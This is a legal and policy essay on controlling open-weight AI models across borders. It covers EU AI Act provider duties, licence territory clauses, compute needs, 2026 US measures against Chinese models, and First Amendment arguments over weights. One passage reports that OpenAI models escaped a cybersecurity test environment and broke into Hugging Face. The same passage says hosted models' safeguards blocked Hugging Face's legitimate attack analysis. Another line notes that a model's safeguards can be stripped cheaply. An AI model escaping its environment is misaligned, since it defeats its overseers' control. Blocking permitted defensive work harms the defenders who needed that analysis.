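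The EU AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Giving the model away in the course of business counts as placing it on the market. A developer in California or Shenzhen who posts weights for Europeans to download can therefore be a provider even without an office in Europe.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover developers who try to keep their models out of the EU market. If a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission regards the model as being on the EU market too and normally treats the developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal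 way", including its use in products meant for that market, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider.

An exclusion therefore transfers duties to someone else. The Commission wants someone to be answerable for every general-purpose model in use in the EU, and the company selling the product is the obvious candidate once the developer has withdrawn.

Tencent's HunyuanImage clause fits the exception well, since it bars both use and distribution in the EU. Meta's is a poor fit because it refuses European firms a licence but expressly lets companies from elsewhere sell products containing the models to Europeans. If a Texas company does so, Meta has not excluded the EU in the Commission's sense and probably remains the provider, with the duties it might have hoped to avoid.

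The guidelines do not specify what form the exclusion must take. A developer could put it in the licence and leave the download open to European IP addresses, but the Commission also treats posting a model for direct download on the EU market as placing it on that market. Blocking those addresses as well would make the developer's intention harder to dispute. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

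### A French firm and a copied model

Suppose a developer outside the EU releases a general-purpose image model on terms like Tencent's and blocks downloads from European addresses. Someone in Brazil accepts the licence, downloads the weights and posts them on an open website. A firm in Lyon downloads that copy, builds a design tool on it and sells the tool in France.

The Brazilian has almost certainly broken the contract, because he promised to distribute the model only inside the Territory and then offered it worldwide. Under terms like Tencent's, the developer would have to sue him in Hong Kong, and a judgment might be worth little against an uploader who has no money or can't be identified.

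The French firm never clicked to accept a licence. Under Tencent's terms, using the model counts as acceptance, but a court might not hold the firm to a document it had never seen, and the Brazilian may have posted the weights without it. Even if he included it, a developer using Tencent's wording would struggle to argue that a firm in Lyon had agreed to the licence and broken it, because the licence opens by stating, in capital letters, that it does not apply in the European Union.

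The developer's better argument is that the firm has no licence at all, so its copying of the model infringes copyright. Trusting the Brazilian would be no defence, because he had no right to give permission for France.

The argument works only if copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful. EU law protects a work that is its author's own intellectual creation, and a training run sets the weights automatically. The developer would have to show that people's creative choices are present in the weights themselves, not only in the design of the training. A separate EU right protects databases, but it generally belongs only to makers based in the EU, and weights may not count as a database. Copyright clearly covers the program that loads and runs the model, because it is ordinary software with human authors, but the firm could write its own program or use another.

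If copyright covers the weights, the Brazilian probably infringed it by posting them in a way his licence did not allow, and the French firm probably infringed it by copying them. If copyright does not cover them, the territorial clause is only a promise by the people who accepted it. Trade secret law would not protect the weights either, because the developer published them itself.

The developer has clearly excluded the EU, so on the Commission's approach to the AI Act it owes no duties for the model there. The Brazilian did not develop the model or have it developed for him, so he does not fit the Act's definition of a provider, and the Commission would find him hard to reach anyway. The French firm is the only remaining party that could owe duties under the Act.

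The firm is certainly the provider of its own design tool. From December 2, 2026, it must mark the tool's pictures as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It is harder to say whether the firm is also the provider of the model. The Commission's example concerns a company that received the model outside the EU, whereas this firm downloaded it in Lyon, from a stranger. But the same reasoning easily applies, because the firm has put the model on the EU market inside its product and nobody else will take responsibility for it.

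The firm has a respectable defence, because the Act describes a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the firm did neither. The Commission stretches that definition to avoid leaving a gap, and the EU court might not go that far. But relying on this defence would be risky for a small company. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to withdraw a model from the market.

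Complying would be no easier, because the firm would have to document how someone else trained the model and summarise data it has never seen. The developer has this information but excluded the EU, quite possibly to avoid this work. A cautious firm in Lyon would choose another model, even though it could easily download the weights and the developer might lose a copyright case.

So the clause may have its greatest effect through legislation rather than through the licence itself. The clause keeps a careful company from building on the model because the company would inherit legal duties it cannot perform. A hobbyist in Lyon who makes pictures is not placing anything on the market and can largely ignore all of this.

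### What a country limit can cost the developer

Developers who limit a release by country may lose some legal advantages of releasing it to everyone. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model qualifies only if its developer lets anyone obtain, use, change and share it. The European Commission allows developers to verify users for safety and security, but not to discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

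A developer who has successfully excluded the EU has no use for the exemption, but one who serves Europe and turns away people from some other country could well need it. For example, an American company that refused Chinese users to satisfy the US government might have to complete more paperwork for the EU as a result.

The EAR's exclusion for published software creates a similar difficulty, because it does not cover software released with restrictions on further dissemination. A licence that forbids people to pass the weights to certain countries is, on a plain reading, such a restriction, even if the developer added it to comply with export controls. The weights might then not count as published, in which case the EAR would still apply to them. Whether the developer needed an export licence would depend on the model and the destination. It is less clear that an address check restricts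 dissemination in this sense, because the people who pass it may remain free to share the file.

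## Hosts, companies, computing power and the view that states should control use

The cautious firm in Lyon would avoid a model it could easily download, because of the legal duties attached. Some people want states to rely on such caution deliberately. They argue that a government that cannot recall a file can still decide which companies may host it, sell access to it or build products on it.

In one version of this view, Khawam argues for applying export controls at chokepoints that many users have to pass through, such as companies that rent out computing power. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, has pointed out that a government could also bar companies from hosting or using models it has not approved. Neither approach would require officials to find and delete any copies.

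### Why running a large model takes more than a download

Eric Corley could put DeCSS at the end of a magazine article, and his readers could run it on a home computer. A large model needs far more storage. A model with one trillion weights, each stored as a 4-bit number, takes up four trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes (GB). Downloading it over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 67 minutes.

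An hour's wait won't stop anyone from copying the file, but running the model is harder. To answer quickly, a computer has to keep the weights in the fast memory of specialised processors. A common data-centre processor holds 80 GB, so 500 GB of weights require at least seven. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a company with many customers needs many such sets.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other model sizes, at 4 bits per weight and one gigabit per second. Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

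| Model | Weights | File size | Download time | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 1, or an ordinary laptop |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | 33 minutes | 4 |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 3 hours 7 minutes | 18 |

Anyone who wants to offer Kimi K3 to the public needs 18 data-centre processors. Hardly anyone has these at home, so an operator has to buy or rent them, usually from a large company that a government can identify and fine. Judge Kaplan thought the law had to stop the distribution of DeCSS because acting against each use would come too late. A model as large as Kimi K3 may have few enough operators for a state to act against its use directly.

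These processor counts are for quick answers. A patient user can run a model on fewer processors by keeping most of the weights in cheaper, ordinary memory and waiting longer for each reply.

### Small models and rented machines

Critics of this approach point out that many useful models are small. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB. Cutting each weight to 4 bits, a kind of compression called quantisation, reduces that to 3.5 GB but loses some accuracy. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, to give it some of the large model's abilities. A control on data-centre computing therefore covers only what small models cannot yet do, and it covers less as they improve.

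Anyone with a modest budget can also afford to run large models. If a processor rents for, say, $3 an hour, a small firm could run the trillion-weight model on seven of them for an eight-hour day for $168. The need for hardware keeps out casual users much more than it keeps out companies or organised criminals.

Renting also lets people use machines in another country. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains, a cloud service can give a foreign customer the same computing power without shipping any hardware. The House Select Committee on China found that China "bypasses AI chip export controls through the cloud". Members of Congress responded with the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict such rentals, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*.

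Americans could use the same method to get around an American rule. If Washington barred American clouds from running Kimi K3, a company in Ohio could rent machines in Singapore and run it there. To prevent this, the government would have to regulate the Ohio company's use as well. American hosts might also miss some violations at home, because a cloud company that rents out whole machines may not know which model a customer is running.

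### What Washington considered in July 2026

American officials had considered several controls on Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning that would discourage companies from using Chinese models.
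- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four.

The liability order might have worked much like a ban on hosting. A cloud company probably could not guarantee the security of a model it did not train, and few would accept unlimited liability for one product among many. Most would likely have dropped Chinese models even without a ban. The order might not have covered a company running a model on its own machines, depending on how broadly the White House defined hosting.

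The Entity List fits the purpose less well, because it mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, whereas here they are receiving its models. Just Security called it a "puzzling idea" to impose export controls on imports. Axios' sources thought a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, is already on the list and American companies still run its models.

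Moonshot revived the debate with Kimi K3, which it announced on July 16, 2026, posting the weights on July 27. Between those dates, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling an American model, Anthropic's Fable, on a large scale. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to make a difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that if distillation amounts to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

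Senior officials also discussed forbidding American cloud companies to do business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. Under such a ban, the biggest American hosts could not have made that agreement, so they would have had to drop the model or break the licence. A small firm running Kimi K3 for its own staff would not have needed to deal with Moonshot.

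Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter opposing broad limits that Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed on July 24. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

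The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still support a rule against particular Chinese developers. OpenAI may have done both. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both cited national security in pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

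After the industry's protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In August it completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Its drafters specified that it should not be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models, as "an access and procurement fight".

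### What has become law

The restrictions Congress has enacted all work through the government's own purchasing, as Sharma wrote in September. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has also been barred from contracting directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. That list includes Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the search company Baidu, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denies having military ties.

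A ban on buying from Alibaba does not clearly stop an American contractor from using a free copy of Qwen. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would close that gap by covering models as well as sellers. According to Zhou, section 1651 would require the Pentagon to forbid buying, deploying or using models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent. The section would also restrict "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by retraining, distillation, compression or merging.

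By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The December 8 text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill.

On October 1 two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would extend a ban to the whole federal government. Agencies would have to remove Chinese models and could not buy software that relies on them. A software company in Ohio that had built its product on Qwen would have to rebuild it or give up federal customers. The bill makes limited exceptions, including for security research. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), another bill advancing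 in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

In the same month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). An advisory does not forbid anything, though it may make companies more cautious.

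By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the distillation claims, and private American companies could still generally host, sell and build on Chinese open-weight models. A government can more easily start with its own purchasing, since it can usually choose its suppliers without new powers over the public. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful.

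### The House report and the comparison with Huawei

On November 20 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They had investigated for seven months and examined three companies as examples: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash had signed the industry letter in defence of open weights.

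Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, and the House committees do not appear to allege that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor broke a law.

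Those facts affect which controls would work. A ban on paying Alibaba would not affect Airbnb, which pays it nothing. Nor would blocking Alibaba's servers, because Airbnb's copies run in America. A rule about what Airbnb may use in its own products would work, and the company is large and visible enough that it would almost certainly comply.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models that went into a product. They did not propose a general ban on private use.

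The chairs compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congressional investigators warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairs argue that models will be harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

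They are right that tracing is harder. Developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. A buyer may have to rely on the seller to say which model a product uses, and sellers do not always volunteer this. Anysphere acknowledged that it had built its latest product on a Moonshot model, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported. If sellers had to provide a bill of materials, a company that lied to the government to win a contract could at least face heavy penalties.

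The committees say replacing a model can take months, but unlike replacing Huawei equipment, it doesn't require removing radios from towers, and a company that is not too dependent on one model can switch to another fairly cheaply. Sharma also points out that nobody has publicly confirmed that any state has used a backdoor in Huawei equipment for espionage. She thinks the real danger was dependence on a supplier that everyone had to return to. Users of models depend on the developer for the next version, which the developer can withhold or charge for, and Beijing is reportedly considering limits of its own.

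The committees also worry about attackers. They report that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule on corporate use would do very little to prevent such attacks, because someone willing to break into a bank will ignore a list of approved models. A rule for hosts might have made the attack harder if the attacker had needed a commercial cloud, but not if a smaller model on private machines was enough.

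### What restrictions would cost American companies

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that Chinese open models save American companies money and let them keep their data on their own machines. A company that lost access to these models could pay more for a closed model, use a weaker open one or do without. The House committees concede that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance companies want. They recommend building one, and Reflection's Beam is an early attempt.

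Companies could also lose a defensive tool. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because real attack commands look much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits them. The company then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites the episode as a reason not to ban foreign open models outright.

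The example is persuasive, but it supports an exception for security work better than it supports leaving all use unregulated. An American open model without those safeguards could also have done the work if it had been good enough, and hosted providers could give verified defenders more freedom.

Both supporters and opponents of restrictions have commercial interests. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs models, so it gains when more companies run their own. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. The security arguments may still be sound, but if a government lets a few American companies help decide which rivals' models are safe, those companies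 will probably find fault with the cheaper ones.

On the other side, Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Record that companies will ignore security to lower their upfront costs. Airbnb saves money by using Qwen, but its guests would suffer some of the harm if the model mishandled their data. That is a fair reason for some regulation, and it applies to careless use of any model, wherever it was trained.

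Just Security proposes making access to the American market conditional on safety tests for all capable models, open or closed, American or Chinese. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control, and officials could withdraw a model if a later test found a flaw. Withdrawing an open model could only stop law-abiding hosts and companies from using it, since the copies would remain. But the proposal would spare companies a ban based only on where a developer is located, and China already requires developers to submit models for review before offering them to its public.

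Restrictions on government purchasing may also spread to the private sector. A software company with both federal and private customers might find it too expensive to maintain two versions of a product, one with a Chinese model and one without. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect on defence contractors and regulated industries.

### Countries that build on open models

Most governments, universities and startups will never afford to train a leading model from scratch, but they can adapt an open one to their own language and laws. Many choose a Chinese model. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security, though downloads do not measure actual use.

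Sharma reports that countries such as Malaysia see Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". A government that has the weights can keep running them if it quarrels with the supplier, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access overnight in June 2026. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have built on both American and Chinese models to avoid depending on either country.

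If Washington restricted American open releases as well as Chinese ones, these users would probably turn further towards China. A narrower rule against hosting Chinese models could affect them too. Sharma notes that African projects to build national AI systems rely heavily on American clouds. A Kenyan ministry that rented machines from one could lose its Chinese model under that American rule, even if Kenya had no objection to the model. The ministry could switch to an American open model, if a good enough one existed, or move to a Chinese cloud, perhaps the one Huawei has opened in Egypt, where the rule would be much harder to enforce.

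## Is distributing model weights protected speech?

A rule against posting model weights affects the people who publish them, whereas a rule on who may host Kimi K3 mainly affects companies that run the model. Publishers can argue in court that a ban on posting weights censors speech, but American courts have not settled whether that argument succeeds.

The four views on territorial control depend to different degrees on whether distributing weights is protected speech. People who think states lose control of code once it is published would like courts to strike down any ban on posting it. Those who would regulate working code can concede that weights are speech, because the film studios beat Eric Corley even though the court treated DeCSS as speech. A law that forced publishers to check each visitor's country would also burden their speech, but less than a ban would. Controls on use avoid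 much of the dispute but not all of it, because people use models to read and write.

If the First Amendment does not cover weights, the government needs little more than a rational reason to restrict them. If it does, courts will apply at least intermediate scrutiny. A law that targets the content of speech normally faces strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. To pass, the law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

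### The argument that weights only instruct a machine

In early 2024 a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on open-weight models. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led a joint letter warning that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein wrote his article that April partly to answer the letter. He placed code on a spectrum according to how much it serves to communicate ideas rather than to make a machine work. He put weights at the machine end because people use them for inference, the calculation that turns an input into a reply.

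He considered the objection that weights might be scientific data even if nobody learns much from reading them, since the same is true of a seismograph's raw output and weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training text. He replied that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

Rozenshtein then wrote *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* for Lawfare with two other scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They relied on a Supreme Court test for when conduct counts as communication, which requires that a person intend a particular message and that the audience be likely to understand it. They argued that weights fail both requirements because no person writes them and hardly anyone can interpret them. Leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

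The Lawfare article defended SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or else take precautions against misuse. A developer can't maintain most precautions once other people have the weights, so the bill would have prevented some open releases. The article compared this to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily keeps protesters from burning effigies. It accepted that a regulator could go too far, for instance by rejecting every certificate unread, and that a law against AI criticism of the government would be unconstitutional.

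Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably doesn't cover weights but probably does cover the code that trains and runs a model, because engineers write and discuss that code. They liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But the *Bernstein* panel left object code undecided, and the court in *Corley* later held that the First Amendment covers it when programmers share it with one another, so the comparison doesn't settle whether weights are protected.

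Rozenshtein conceded that the First Amendment would apply if someone released weights as a protest against AI regulation, though he expected the government to win if its aim was unrelated to suppressing the message. He also conceded that restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if nobody reads the game's object code.

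He thought the second concession mattered little in practice, since most people used closed models or reached open ones through the cloud. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's hosted models.

### The argument that weights are made from speech and produce it

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, disagrees with Rozenshtein and his colleagues about what weights are. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he distinguishes a model's weights from the algorithms that use them. He argues that the algorithms are instructions, which courts give governments a good deal of room to regulate. He considers the weights data, which in a language model represent a vast body of human writing that the developer has selected.

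In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation on social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling and presenting other people's speech can be expressive. Paradis argues that choosing training data is the same kind of editorial judgement. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should have to pass strict scrutiny.

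Paradis doesn't think model weights fall outside the First Amendment just because people can't read them. People can't read the surface of a compact disc either, and the First Amendment still covers what is on it. He accepts that a language model differs much more from its sources than a disc does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes that difference matter.

A court could well think that a language model differs in important ways from a CD player or a newspaper. A CD player reproduces a recording that somebody made and chose to release, whereas a language model produces sentences that nobody has composed. A newspaper's readers see the articles its editor selected, but a model's users rarely see the training texts. Paradis's argument is most convincing against a law about a model's political slant, where the government would be overriding the developer's editorial choices, and weaker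 against a law about a model's ability to break into computers.

Paradis would give the weights more protection than the code, almost the reverse of Mark and Scher, who would protect the code but not the weights. He limits his claim to language models, and assumes that a protein-folding model would get only whatever protection scientific data generally get.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the American who wanted to read the *Peking Review*.

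A Chinese developer such as Moonshot may have no First Amendment rights in what it publishes from China, but under *Lamont* an American who wants to download Kimi K3 could assert his own right to receive it. Barthold also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court held that a city could not make a bookseller liable for every obscene book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer lawful ones. A website that hosts models could make a similar argument if the government held it liable for every file.

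Both arguments require a court to extend protection from a model's outputs to its weights. Corliss Lamont wanted to read a magazine, whereas someone who downloads weights gets a tool that can write text, find software flaws or do many other things. Courts sometimes protect the tools of speech, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. But that tax singled out the press, which a law about models' hacking ability would not do.

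Courts have not even settled whether a model's outputs are speech. A chatbot company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In 2025 she refused, saying that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks she was plainly wrong. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

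The argument closest to the old encryption cases concerns research. The industry letter Microsoft published describes open-weight models as models anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". Researchers do all of these things when they measure what happens inside a model or retrain it to test an explanation, and they post the altered weights so that others can check the result. CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that the department might have to tailor its policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the particular release and the court.

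### One weights file under three approaches

Suppose a university team in Pittsburgh discovers that an unusual kind of training data makes a small language model good at finding software flaws. The team publishes a paper, the training code and the model's weights so that other researchers can test the finding. The weights are seven billion numbers in a 14-gigabyte file. Congress has made it a crime to post the weights of any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, and this model does. The team asks a court to block the law.

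Pennsylvania is in the Third Circuit, so the team has to show that its own use of the weights communicates ideas. *Bloomberg Law's Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how "expressive" judges find their code. The team's case is mixed under the court's five considerations.

The case for treating model weights as protected speech is weaker because nobody wrote the numbers or can read them. The team could answer that the judges expected some files not to fit the old categories and left room to consider how such files work.

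The team can strengthen its case with evidence of how people use the file in context. It could describe laboratories that have examined the model's internals to see which parts respond to a flaw, or retrained it without the unusual data. The government would reply that far more people simply run the model on software they want to fix or attack.

The team would say that it is communicating with other researchers by releasing the weights. The government would reply that the team does that through its paper, and that the weights pass from the team to a computer. The team also can't choose its audience on an open website. Limiting the release to verified researchers would strengthen the team's argument, but the release would no longer be open.

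The Pittsburgh team's best argument is probably its purpose. The Third Circuit paid close attention to purpose in discussing *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which someone passed on an illegal recording of a telephone call about union negotiations. The Supreme Court treated handing over the recording as speech, like handing out a pamphlet, because the aim was to let the recipient hear what the callers had said. The team similarly wants to give its readers the evidence for a claim. A company that posted the same file to attract customers would have a weaker argument.

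The team would find it hardest to show what the file communicates. The paper states the finding, and the weights let a reader check it. A biologist who sends a colleague a bacterial culture also lets him check a finding, but few people would call the culture speech. The team would have to persuade the court that weights are more like a table of results than a culture.

The court did not say how to weigh these points, but the team's genuine scientific purpose should help keep its file from counting as purely functional code. A detailed complaint would probably survive an early motion to dismiss, unlike Defense Distributed's. The team could still lose later on whether the First Amendment covers the file, once both sides had produced evidence.

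In Ohio, where *Junger* is binding, the team might not need such detailed evidence. The Third Circuit reads *Junger* as holding that the First Amendment covers source code merely because it could be used expressively. If that reasoning extends to weights, the First Amendment covers the team's file and probably the company's too, since researchers can study either.

But *Junger* concerned source code, and a judge could limit it to that. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which trained musicians can read. No amount of training lets anyone read weights that way. Blackman and Flores ask the Supreme Court to rule on "communicative computer code", and even if they win, a developer would still have to show that weights are communicative.

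If the Pittsburgh team did get past that point in Ohio, the government could have trouble defending the law. Under *Junger*, it would have to explain what the country gains by keeping this small model off the internet when Zhipu's newest model is already public and, according to the House committees, can build complete cyberattack tools.

Under *Corley*, which binds courts in New York, the result depends on who receives the code. Recipients who only run the model would not help the team's case because, as the Third Circuit notes, a user's brief action to start a program doesn't turn the program's function into speech.

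The team would naturally argue that it is sharing code as one programmer does with another, which the Second Circuit held the First Amendment covers, even for object code. But the court relied on the fact that experienced programmers can sometimes read object code. Researchers learn from weights only by running them or analysing them with other software. A judge could accept that as a modern way of reading, or could treat the weights like the padlock in Orin Kerr's example, which is not speech even though people can learn from it by taking it apart.

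Persuading a court that the First Amendment covers model weights might not help the team much in New York. Congress based the hypothetical law on what a model can do, just as it based the ban on DVD decryption tools on what those tools can do. *Corley* upheld the DVD ban without closely examining how much it would help, so a court following *Corley* would probably uphold the hypothetical law too.

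| | Third Circuit | *Junger* | *Corley* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the First Amendment cover the research team's weights? | Possibly, with evidence about their purpose and use | Yes on a broad reading, but the case concerned source code | Possibly, as a communication between researchers |
| What if a company posts them only to win customers? | Probably not | Yes on the same broad reading | Doubtful, unless other programmers learn from them |
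| If they are covered, does the ban survive? | The court has not said how strictly it would review a ban | Only if the government shows that it will really help | Probably |

A commercial developer would therefore do best in a court that read *Junger* broadly. The research team has a reasonable chance of First Amendment coverage under all three approaches, but it would much rather argue its case in Ohio than in New York.

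### Why a licence before release is harder to defend

Congress could instead have written the imaginary law to make the team pay if someone used its weights to cause harm, or to require a licence before release.

If the law imposes a penalty only after harm occurs, the team can publish at once. Whoever sues has to prove in court that the harm happened and that the team is legally responsible, so the judge can examine actual events. The threat of a large penalty may still deter some researchers from publishing. But a licensing rule stops everyone from publishing until an official approves, and the official has to predict harm that may never occur. If testing takes six months, the team has to wait six months even if it gets the licence, and a rival in Toronto may publish first.

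Waiting for weights to cause harm may leave no adequate remedy. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network, no court can take the file back, and the university may be unable to pay for the damage. Investigators may never find out which model the criminals used. The government therefore has its best practical reason to act before release, when the constitutional objection is also strongest.

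Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. The classic kind forbids someone to publish particular information. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

Only one court appears to have squarely considered secrets that the law classifies from the moment they are created. In that case, in 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The publication of similar material in a newspaper then led the government to drop the case, so no higher court ruled on the order.

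A licensing scheme is the other kind of prior restraint, an administrative one. Mark and Scher explain that when such a scheme covers speech, courts require clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, all of which the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked. The government must also bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The Supreme Court requires less when a scheme does not depend on content. It held so in a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, but still expected adequate standards and access to a court.

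The level of scrutiny may therefore depend heavily on how officials test a model. Checking whether it can break into a practice computer looks like a test of function. If officials instead ask it about biological weapons and read the answers, a judge may think they are regulating content. Mark and Scher accept that strict scrutiny might then apply, but they think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

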